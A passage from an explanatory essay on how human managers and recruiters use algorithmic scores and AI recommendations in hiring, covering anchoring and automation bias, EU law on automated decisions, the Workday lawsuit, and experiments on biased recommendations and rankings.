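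The comparison is also slightly unfair to people working with AI, because researchers choose the better of the person alone and the AI alone after seeing how both performed. If the two are about equally good, choosing the higher scorer partly rewards luck. AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, while its three authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

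Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This was an exploratory comparison between experiments, so other differences between them could explain the result. But it suggests a practical arrangement for hiring, in which a formula combines the scores and the manager looks for facts that make those scores misleading. She would then be doing something the formula can't, without redoing its arithmetic in her head.

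### Someone to answer for the decision

The argument from responsibility would apply even if managers never predicted better than a formula. Being turned down for a job affects a person's income and career, so an applicant can reasonably expect somebody to give reasons, listen to an objection and change the decision if it was wrong.

A formula sometimes makes it easier to give reasons. In the first example, the employer could tell the applicant that 40 of her 70 points came from cognitive ability and only 9 from the interview. The manager who predicted 50 might struggle to be as exact. A complex AI model may not have this advantage, because the employer may have no comparable breakdown to offer.

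An employer could also make someone responsible for the whole formula, including its weights. That person could defend the procedure, but would need the power to overrule a score to correct a mistake about one applicant. Listening to objections is also one of the better ways to find broken legs, the unusual facts that a formula doesn't take into account. For example, an applicant knows if a fire alarm went off during her test, but the manager may not.

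A manager isn't responsible for a decision in this sense just because her name is on it. If a company gives her 40 files an hour and asks for written reasons only when she disagrees with the score, disagreeing takes extra time that she doesn't have. If a hire goes badly, she will take the blame for a choice that the score in effect determined. A fairer arrangement would give her time to read the files and ask for reasons whether she agrees or disagrees.

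### When a score is legally the decision

European data protection law distinguishes decisions people make with software from decisions software makes alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as it stood in 2023, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble lists "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example.

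An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So an employer that qualifies for one of these exceptions can use a score as a verdict, as long as someone is available to reconsider it afterwards.

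This seems to make Article 22 easy to avoid by having a person sign off on every score. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets, and said that its customers made the decisions.

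The Court had to decide whether the score itself was an automated decision. It held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability, and that SCHUFA had produced the score by automated processing. In holding that the score significantly affected the person, the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. It concluded that calculating a score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with someone.

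The CJEU's reasoning also concerned who would be responsible for explaining the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it doesn't have the information.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved. The same score could therefore be a decision in one market and only information in another. By the same reasoning, a vendor's score for job applicants could be a decision if employers rejected nearly everyone who scored badly. However, this is an inference from a credit case, and the judgment doesn't say how strongly a customer must rely on a score. How the reasoning applies to an employer that builds and uses its own tool is less clear, because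 the Court was concerned about a gap between two organisations.

Measuring pull would help to settle such cases, because agreement with a score doesn't show how much the score influenced the decision. Two companies could have identical ordinary records, with recruiters at both rejecting 95 of every 100 low-scoring applicants. If both companies hid the score from recruiters for a random sample of files, recruiters at one might still reject 93 of every 100 low scorers, while those at the other might reject only 60. Seeing the score would then change about two decisions per 100 at the first company and about 35 at the second.

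The CJEU relied on a finding about how often decisions agreed with the score, but "draws strongly" seems to describe how much the score influenced them. Agreement and influence may be close in lending if a bank knows little about a borrower apart from the score. Recruiters often read the same CV that the software scored, so they may reach the same answer without relying on the score. A company with a high rate of agreement could have a reasonable defence, but it would need evidence of what its recruiters decide without the score.

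### A duty to be aware of automation bias

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used in employment. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. The Act mentions in particular systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, so describing a score as a reference doesn't remove the duty.

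The duty doesn't yet apply to hiring systems. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leaves the oversight duty unchanged. Under the amendment, a hiring system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

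Awareness of automation bias may not help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the requirement is hard to enforce and that its focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A recruiter with 40 files to review an hour will rely on the score whatever the provider tells her. Shu's results are another reason for doubt, because people who can't accurately report how much a number influenced them may struggle to correct for it.

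A provider might try to comply by putting a warning on the screen. A regulator could easily check that the warning was there, but not whether recruiters were relying too much on the score. To judge that, the regulator would need to know how much the score changed recruiters' decisions and how accurate the score was, because a careful recruiter may be right to follow a good score closely.

### Workday and the question of who decides

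A US lawsuit against the software company Workday raises the same question about who makes the decision. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used Workday's platform. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* recounts that he told the Wall Street Journal one rejection arrived in the middle of a weekend night, which made him suspect that nobody had read his application.

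Mobley and the applicants who have joined him claim that Workday's software disproportionately screens out people by race, age and disability. On *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, one of the firm's lawyers says the plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools evaluated and ranked applicants, and automatically rejected some. Workday denies the claims. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that "our customers maintain full control of their hiring process".

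SCHUFA had made much the same defence. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case against Workday to continue, including the argument that the company could be acting as an "agent" of the employers. On 22 June 2026 she refused most of Workday's request to dismiss the amended complaint, as Black Enterprise reported in *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Claims under California's employment discrimination law and the federal Americans with Disabilities Act can go ahead, even for applicants and jobs outside California. She dismissed, on procedural grounds, a claim about discrimination against Asian American applicants.

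None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated or how much influence it had. Workday's statement is about its customers' authority, but an employer can have full authority over its hiring while its recruiters accept every recommendation. If some employers let the software reject applicants automatically, they treated its output as a verdict. Others may have used the same ranking only to choose which applications to read first. Records of how many low-ranked applications recruiters opened, and how many of those applicants they interviewed, would help distinguish these two kinds of employer.

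## Whether the pull is a bias or a sensible use of information

If a manager would have predicted 50 but settles on 62 after seeing the formula's 70, she has moved 12 points towards the formula. If the formula usually predicts better than she does, a rational person would also have moved, perhaps further. Moving towards an aid therefore doesn't by itself show bias. To show bias, researchers need a standard for how far she should have moved, or an experiment in which the aid's information can't explain the move.

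### A dispute over 85% accuracy

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats people's agreement with an AI as a sign of anchoring bias. Its experiments were not about hiring. In the first, 47 people from Mechanical Turk predicted whether students would pass a class. They saw facts about each student, such as weekly study hours and past failures, along with a statistical model's prediction. To "induce anchoring bias", the researchers told participants that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases on which this was true.

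In the 36 test cases, the predictions on the screen were right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct ones. Participants rejected these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case, and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues think people adjust too little from the prediction they see, and that extra time partly corrects this. The trend is only just statistically significant.

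In the blog post *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) objects that participants were acting sensibly, since the researchers had told them the model was 85% accurate and the practice cases had confirmed it. The effect of time is consistent with either bias or sensible deference. Someone who defers to the AI unless she sees a clear reason not to will also find more such reasons in 25 seconds than in 10.

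Rastogi and colleagues have an answer in principle, because they define anchoring bias as giving the AI's output more weight than probability theory warrants. They represent this weight by an exponent, β. Suppose a participant is right 62% of the time on her own, which is about how well unaided people did in the second experiment, and believes that the model is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, then when they disagree she should put the odds that the model is right at

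$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.15}\right)^{\beta} \times \frac{0.38}{0.62}$$

When β is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and the odds are about 3.5 to 1 in the model's favour. When β is 2, she heavily overweights the model, and the odds rise to about 20 to 1. She picks the model's answer in both cases, so we can't tell from her choice whether she is biased. Rastogi and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement rises with β, but it also rises when people believe the AI is accurate.

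The second experiment had 479 participants and used a weaker model, which lacked three useful facts that participants could see. The model's real accuracy was 60%. At that accuracy, the odds above fall slightly below even. People without the AI were right 61.9% of the time, and the four groups who had it averaged between 61.0% and 61.9%.

Those averages combine very different cases. When the model was wrong and had low confidence, unaided people were right 61.8% of the time, while three of the groups with the AI were right only 36% to 38% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues see this as harm from anchoring. Collins replies that anyone who gives advice any weight will do worse when it is wrong and better when it is right, as these participants did. He presents the benefit as something the researchers missed, but their paper acknowledges that anchoring helps when the AI is correct.

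The gains and losses cancelled out because, when unaided people and the model disagreed, each was right about equally often. Their answers differed in about 38 cases out of 100, and the accuracy figures imply that the people were right in about 20 of these and the model in about 18. Participants could have improved only by recognizing in which of these cases the model was right.

The fourth group with the AI also saw whether the model's confidence was low or high. When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, their accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 37.5% in a group with the same time limits but no confidence label. This suggests that participants were partly treating the prediction as evidence, since they relied on it less when they knew it was weak.

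### How far a rational person would move

When a prediction is a number, there is a standard for how far to move. Suppose neither the manager nor the aid predicts too high or too low on average. Let *h* be the typical size of her errors, *a* the typical size of the aid's, both measured as standard deviations, and *r* the correlation between the two. If she gives the aid a weight of *w* and her own estimate the rest, the variance of her final error is

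$$(1-w)^2h^2 + w^2a^2 + 2w(1-w)\,rha$$

This is smallest when

$$w = \frac{h^2 - rha}{h^2 + a^2 - 2rha}$$

Suppose her typical error is 15 points and the aid's is 10. The table shows how far she should move her prediction if she starts at 50 and the aid predicts 70. It also shows her error if she gives the aid a weight of only 0.3, roughly the average in general research on advice.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the aid | Where she should settle | Error at best weight | Error at a weight of 0.3 |
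|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 64 | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 67 | 9.8 | 12.3 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 70 | 10.0 | 12.7 |

When the errors are independent, the manager brings the error down from 10 to 8.3, even though she is much less accurate than the aid. At a correlation of 0.5 she hardly helps, and at 0.67 she adds nothing. In all three rows, someone who moves only 30% of the way toward the aid is less accurate than someone who copies it.

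When a manager and an aid use the same scores, their errors correlate for two reasons. If an applicant made lucky guesses on the ability test, both will predict too high. Performance also depends on things that aren't in the file, such as a bad supervisor or a later illness, so both predictions will err in the same direction.

This second reason explains the last row. Suppose the aid uses the scores as well as anyone could, so its typical error of 10 comes entirely from things nobody could have predicted from the scores. Her error then contains the same unpredictable part, plus her own mistakes. The covariance of the two errors is 10², or 100, and their correlation is 100 / (15 × 10) = 0.67.

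By this standard, many people move too little toward the model's forecast. Collins argues that the usual problem is "anchors being too weak, not too strong", because statistical models tend to beat people at such tasks. He reanalysed data from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's 2018 experiments on adjustable algorithms. Among people who had chosen to use the model, those who could move each forecast by up to 10 points were about as accurate as the model alone, while those who could change ten of the forecasts made them worse.

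The formula is harder for a manager to apply than for her employer, because she doesn't know *h*, *a* or *r* and may have only a vendor's claim about the aid's accuracy. An employer could estimate all three from past predictions if managers had recorded their own before seeing the aid's.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people making yes-or-no decisions with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's own answer and the AI's and always picks the one more likely to be right. It attributes part of the gap between them to following the AI too often or too rarely, and the rest to following it in the wrong cases.

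Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance only a little. Their performance suffered mostly because they followed the AI on the wrong questions. Reducing the pull on every question would have done little for these people, who needed help seeing when the AI was likely to be wrong.

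### The same information in a different order

A person who weighs evidence properly should reach the same estimate whether she reads the applicant's file first or the aid's output first. Researchers can therefore keep the information the same and change only the order. If people's estimates end up closer to the aid's when they see its output first, the information in that output can't explain the difference.

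Changing the aid's number doesn't separate anchoring from sensible trust in the aid. Researchers raised criminal defendants' risk scores by three points for some participants and lowered them by three for others. The same defendants received an average rating of 5.96 from the first group and 3.88 from the second. But the participants didn't know the scores were false, so people who simply trusted a credible source would also have shifted their ratings.

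An order effect does not show which order produced the error. People who see the aid first may stay too close to it, while people who answer first may stay too close to their own number. If there is no order effect, people might be weighing the aid correctly or giving it too much weight in both orders. We can only tell by comparing the weight they give the aid with the best weight, or their predictions with actual outcomes.

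Order also can't reveal a penalty for disagreeing. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models someone who suffers an extra loss if she goes against a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. In a hiring version of the model, a manager who considers hiring a bad applicant and rejecting a good one equally harmful should hire anyone with less than a 50% chance of failing. If the software recommends rejection and her boss would blame her twice as much for a bad hire made against its advice, her limit drops to 33%.

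The manager would then reject an applicant she believes has a 40% chance of failing. Her estimate hasn't changed, so this is neither anchoring nor learning, and it would happen whichever she saw first. An employer could look for this by asking managers for a prediction as well as a decision. Online experiments will mostly miss it because participants have no boss to answer to.

### Order experiments outside hiring

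The experiments on predicting reoffending found that order had little effect on accuracy. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports that asking people for their own prediction first improved accuracy only marginally in a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen. An experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, published in 2021, used 531 people from Mechanical Turk and profiles of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. It found no clear difference in accuracy between the two orders and no sign of anchoring.

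Guo and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data and reached a different conclusion about reliance. People who judged before seeing the tool's prediction came closer to the ideal level of reliance, although they were slightly worse at telling which predictions to follow. This result needs some caution because the measure of reliance depends on what people would have decided alone, and those who saw the prediction immediately never recorded an unaided decision.

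Fogliato and colleagues' 2022 experiment provides clearer evidence of an order effect. Nineteen veterinary radiologists, with a median of nine years' experience, looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The researchers assigned 11 radiologists to see the AI's output along with the X-ray and eight to make a provisional diagnosis first, which they could revise after seeing the output. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled each image earlier.

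| Measure | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Findings flagged by the AI that radiologists called present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The "clearer" findings are the ones the researchers expected radiologists to disagree about least. Showing the AI's output first made radiologists more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the overall difference in accuracy was too small for an experiment of this size to confirm. The extra pull came mostly from findings that weren't life-threatening. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups marked it as present 67% and 65% of the time.

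The AI's flags provide a second test. Radiologists could see the AI's confidence in each finding, plus a red triangle if it was 60% or higher. A finding at 60% is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%, so the triangle added little information. Yet at the threshold, the estimated chance that radiologists would call a finding present jumped by 24 percentage points when they saw the AI's output first, compared with 11 points when they diagnosed first. They might reasonably have taken the triangle as advice on when to call a finding present, but that wouldn't by itself explain the difference, because the triangle was the same in both orders.

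This is good evidence that some of the pull was anchoring, but not that the radiologists relied on the AI too much. The AI alone was 94% accurate, and the rounded figures imply that, in both groups, it was right in roughly two-thirds of the cases where a radiologist's final diagnosis still differed from it. On average, then, anchoring moved the radiologists in a useful direction, and they would have been more accurate if they had moved further toward the AI's diagnosis.

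Radiologists who made their diagnoses before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of 10,560 afterward, or about 5% of the diagnoses that had disagreed with the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues point to research on why people find it hard to reverse a decision, including reluctance to waste effort already spent and a preference for evidence that confirms what they think.

### A hiring experiment on when to show the ranking

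*Changing the means of managerial work* (Langer, König and Busch, 2020) tested the effect of the order in which people saw a ranking of applicants and the applicants' own presentations. Its 122 participants, mostly students, imagined they were choosing sales managers for a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, they could listen to one-minute recordings of six applicants introducing themselves, then chose one to hire.

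One group saw an automated ranking before hearing the recordings. A second group listened, made a provisional choice, then saw the same ranking and could change their minds. A third group had no ranking. In each round, the ranking put two applicants into each of three categories, A, B and C. It was always right because the researchers had written the applicants' scripts to fit these categories and checked the scripts with other participants.

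The task was too easy to show whether order affects the quality of hiring. By the fourth round, nearly everyone was choosing an A applicant, with or without the ranking. The two groups with a ranking did slightly better in the first round, but the difference wasn't significant. The ranking was never wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether people who listened first would have been better at rejecting bad advice.

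Langer and colleagues found that people who saw the ranking after making their own choice were more satisfied with their decisions than the other groups (by 0.46 standard deviations). Their confidence in their ability to select staff also grew more over the five rounds. The groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt for the decision or in how long they took.

The ranking agreed with these participants' provisional choices 84% of the time, and they may have taken that agreement as praise. Langer and colleagues raise this possibility, and suggest that a less reliable system might confuse people instead. An employer whose software often contradicts managers can't count on the same rise in satisfaction.

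### What a first estimate gains and costs

Asking people for a first estimate seems to protect them from bad advice but also to make them use good advice less. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off in its review of earlier studies. People who judged first followed fewer wrong recommendations, but experts who judged first also relied less on an AI that was more accurate than they were. People who saw the AI's recommendation first were faster and more confident.

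Making a judgment before seeing the AI's may add little time. Radiologists who diagnosed first took a median of 139 seconds per image, compared with 152 for those who saw the AI at once, although times varied too much for a precise comparison. Those who diagnosed first also found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. In hiring, a manager who has committed to a prediction of 50 could similarly see a score of 70 and not ask anyone why it is so different.

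The manager's first estimate is more valuable if the employer combines it with the aid's prediction by a fixed rule, as in Sawyer's mechanical synthesis, instead of relying on the manager to revise it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for this general approach of combining independent human and AI judgements. One of its tests uses the 2021 reoffending data, but only from participants who made their judgements before seeing the tool's prediction.

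Combining the manager's prediction with the aid's works less well if she has already seen the aid's. Suppose their errors are independent, the best weight on the aid is 0.69, and she correctly moves from 50 to 64. If the employer treats her 64 as an independent opinion and applies the same weight again, the result is 68. This counts the aid twice and raises its total weight to about 0.90. With typical errors of 15 for the manager and 10 for the aid, the error of the final prediction rises from 8.3 to about 9.2, which loses about half of the reduction in error that her judgment could have provided.

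## What people do when the aid is wrong or unfair

A manager who relies heavily on a good aid will follow it on some of the applicants it gets wrong. How much harm this does depends on whether she can tell those applicants from the rest. Sometimes she can, as when the aid marks an applicant down for lacking a degree that the CV clearly lists. Following the aid anyway would be automation bias. Unfairness can be harder to see in a single file. Software that is slightly biased toward men may produce a defensible assessment of every applicant and still shortlist too few women over a year.

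### Biased recommendations between equally good candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct for racial bias in an AI's recommendations. They recruited 528 U.S. residents through Prolific to shortlist men for jobs paying either $30,000 to $35,000 or $110,000 to $135,000 a year.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Names and club memberships signalled their race, and all four had similarly good work histories. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any answer that included him. Every remaining shortlist therefore had either one or two White candidates.

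Participants chose candidates once without recommendations and three times with recommendations from a simulated AI. One set of recommendations was balanced, one was moderately biased, and one included both candidates of one race and neither of the other. To set the moderate level of bias, the researchers had three language models from 2023 and 2024 match résumés to job descriptions, and measured how often White candidates ranked highest. Some participants saw this bias reversed.

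| Recommendations | Higher-paid jobs: AI favours White candidates | Higher-paid jobs: people do | Lower-paid jobs: AI favours White candidates | Lower-paid jobs: people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% | | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 76% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
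| No White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People showed no significant racial preference of their own, but when the AI was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. They departed significantly from the AI's rate only when its bias was extreme, and even then by no more than about 15 percentage points.

The 90% figure is the share of shortlists with two White candidates out of three, not each White candidate's chance of an interview. In higher-paid jobs, it means each White candidate had a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others had a 55% chance. Without the AI, everyone's chance was about 75%. Under moderate bias, the chances were about 88% and 62%, which is still a serious disadvantage for people with equally good work histories.

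This was not automation bias in the strict sense, because these participants were not ignoring signs of a mistake. The four candidates were equally good, so it was reasonable to let a recommendation break the tie. Participants also could not easily have recognised the bias, since each saw only one screen with the extreme bias, and an unbiased system picking two of the four at random would pick two of the same race a third of the time. Anyone who counted recommendations over a few hundred vacancies would have noticed it. A duty to oversee each decision would therefore do little about this kind of unfairness unless somebody also checked the recommendations across vacancies.

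A low opinion of the AI's recommendations didn't reliably protect people from its bias. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 points less likely to favour White candidates for higher-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. People who called the recommendations unimportant did resist one extreme bias, which favoured White candidates for higher-paid jobs and non-White candidates for lower-paid jobs. Their choices shifted by only 4 points on average, compared with 49 when the extreme bias ran the other way. They may have noticed the first bias more easily because it is a more familiar prejudice. This analysis was exploratory, though, and participants gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have called the recommendations unimportant because they had just rejected them.

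Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before the hiring task and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, to detect mental links such as one between being White and having high status. Taking it first made choices about 13% less stereotyped, but none of the comparisons between specific groups was significant. The effect varied with the status of the job but not with the AI's recommendations, so it isn't evidence that the test weakened the AI's influence. Neither participants' test scores nor their hiring experience predicted their choices.

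The researchers had to drop about a third of their 2,300 trials, 345 because participants chose the unqualified candidate and 429 mainly because of an error in the recommendations shown to the first participants. The bias in the moderate condition came from older models, so current hiring software could be more or less biased.

### Bias in the order of a list

An aid can be unfair just by listing some people lower on the page, even if it recommends no one. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, asked 1,079 people on Mechanical Turk to choose workers from lists based on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help with errands and odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, and participants ranked their top four choices.

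Participants saw the workers in TaskRabbit's order, in random order, or in a "fair" order that moved women up in proportion to their share of the site's workers. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to women.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit | First choice: random | First choice: fair | All four choices: TaskRabbit | All four choices: random | All four choices: fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
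| Moving assistance | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

The order mattered much more for the first choice than for the four choices together. The order of a ranked list is therefore a bigger concern for an employer who hires one person from it than for one who interviews several. A random order produced more than half of the fair order's benefit for first choices, so much of the disadvantage came from TaskRabbit's ranking.

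Participants didn't follow the order blindly. On one list, where the men had completed far more tasks than the women, women got no more than 17% of first choices even in the fair order. It was also reasonable to give the ranking some weight, since the researchers had told participants that the algorithm used full résumés they couldn't see. Sühr and colleagues looked for lists with most of the women near the bottom, so their results show the effect of a skewed order but don't indicate how common such orders are.

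### Recruiters who could skip the recommendations

Professional recruiters may be better than online participants at correcting an unbalanced list. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The search results hide names, photos and gender.

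The study collected data on 66,654 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya and Bogers removed jobs that more than one recruiter had worked on and analysed the remaining 58,765. They compared three ways of producing a shortlist:

- **Recruiter alone:** the people whom recruiters contacted in the 21,695 jobs where they skipped the list.
- **Recruiter with AI:** the people whom recruiters contacted in the 37,070 jobs where they looked at the list and could then search for more candidates.
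- **AI alone:** the people at the top of the list for every job, up to the number the recruiter actually contacted. This was hypothetical, because the algorithm never contacted anyone itself.

They measured balance by dividing the shortlisting rate for women on the site by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a US rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as unacceptable. For higher-paid jobs, the moderate bias in Wilson and colleagues' experiment produced a ratio of about 0.71 between the other candidates and White candidates.

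| Shortlist | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiter alone | 0.813 |
| Recruiter with AI | 0.854 |
| Recruiter with AI: people from the list | 0.791 |
| Recruiter with AI: people from later searches | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together are fairer than either alone, and suggest that looking at the recommendations improved the searches that followed. But recruiters decided for each job whether to use the list, often based on its industry and how difficult it seemed, so the comparison was not randomized. Gender balance varies greatly between occupations. Even compared with the CVs in the same category, women's contact ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 2.43 for medical secretaries. If recruiters skipped the list more often for jobs like electrician, their unaided shortlists would include fewer women whatever effect the list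 had.

The algorithm's own lists suggest that this happened. Across all jobs, the full list of 100 had a ratio of 0.642, but for the jobs where recruiters used it, the ratio was 0.659. It must therefore have been about 0.61 for the jobs where they skipped it. That difference of about 0.05 existed before any recruiter had chosen anyone, and it is slightly larger than the difference of 0.041 between recruiters with AI and recruiters alone. The mix of jobs could explain the whole advantage of combining them. (The paper's text gives this advantage as 0.063, but that is the difference between the later searches and recruiters alone.)

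A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. Where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.710 among the algorithm's top candidates and 0.791 among the people recruiters contacted from that list. The mix of jobs can't explain this difference, so recruiters departed from the ranking in a way that reduced its imbalance. We don't know why, since they couldn't see gender directly. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the algorithm may have learned from earlier choices, made when recruiters could still see names and photos.

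More women on a shortlist doesn't necessarily mean better choices, and Jobindex has data on how candidates responded but not on whom employers eventually hired. Jobs with a higher ratio got slightly more positive replies (correlation 0.067), so there is no sign that recruiters gained balance by contacting people who weren't interested.

### Mistakes that people could find by checking

Automation bias is easier to study when the aid makes a clear mistake and the evidence is available. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, put such mistakes into a recruiting dashboard. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants for head of marketing, then did the same for branch manager at a psychosocial service.

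The dashboard's first page rated all ten applicants. Participants could click through to each applicant's background, then to details of their education, abilities and personality, and finally to the transcript of a chatbot interview. In each task, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it failed to recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants had to click past the first page to discover these mistakes.

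Besides asking for a first estimate, an employer might warn people about errors or remind them of their responsibility. The experiment tested both. All participants read basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that they should check the ratings. Another read that data protection law made them responsible for verifying the ratings and that they would have to explain their decisions afterwards.

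| Measure | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second task | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Correct choices out of five, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning made people check more. The difference in detail pages was significant only in the first task, but in the second, people opened significantly more chatbot transcripts. They spent less time on the applicants' background pages in both tasks (121 seconds compared with 234 in the first), so some of the extra checking may have replaced other reading. The responsibility notice made people feel more responsible but had no significant effect on how much they checked.

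Neither message significantly improved the choices. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. Participants also had little room to improve, since they averaged more than four correct choices out of five. If both overrated applicants were in the dashboard's top five, anyone who copied those five would have got at most three right, so most people probably caught at least one of the mistakes.

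People who opened more detail pages tended to choose correctly more often, with a correlation of 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second. Kupfer and colleagues take this as a sign that automation bias harms decisions, but conscientious people may both check more and judge better. The warning also almost doubled the number of detail pages opened without clearly improving choices, so the extra pages may not have been the ones with the mistakes.

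The group that read the warning also rated its own decisions higher (4.26 out of 5) than the group with basic instructions did (3.72). Two of the four questions behind this rating asked whether people had considered all the information and checked the dashboard, so it partly measures effort. Recruiters who become more confident after such a warning may not be catching more errors.

Nobody in the experiment worked without the dashboard. Some participants would probably have overlooked a missing requirement anyway, so the results can't show how many wrong choices the ratings caused.

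A good aid may discourage people from checking it. In an experiment for his 2022 dissertation at Columbia University, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI of higher or lower quality. According to Kaya and Bogers, experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI, but with the higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". Suppose one aid is wrong about 20 applicants in 100 and a wary recruiter catches 12 of those errors, leaving eight. If a better aid is wrong about only ten but she stops checking, all ten remain. An employer who buys the more accurate aid could therefore end up with less accurate decisions.

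### Unfairness without an aid

People working alone can also be unfair, even when they know that their information is distorted. *Algorithms in selection decisions* (Rabinovitch, Budescu and Bereby-Meyer, 2024) reports five online studies in which 1,077 participants chose applicants using a test whose scores depended partly on irrelevant attributes. Suppose half the applicants took a version of a test that was ten points harder. Anyone comparing the two groups should then add ten points to the scores from the harder version, so that a 65 counts as a 75.

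Participants generally failed to make such adjustments on their own, but made better decisions with advice. The advice came from algorithms and from people, and the paper's subtitle describes algorithms as "effective, but unappreciated".

This seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues, whose participants were even-handed until they saw biased recommendations, but the tasks were different. Avoiding a preference for one name over another is fairly easy when two résumés are equally good, whereas correcting a distorted score means doing the same arithmetic for every applicant. A formula can do this reliably if somebody has identified the distortion and built in the right correction.

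AI can also help by collecting better information. *Better Together* (2025) describes two experiments in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. That is a large benefit, but it doesn't show whether recruiters notice when the AI is wrong, or whether the candidates who passed would do the job well.

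### How many correct outputs a person can afford to overturn

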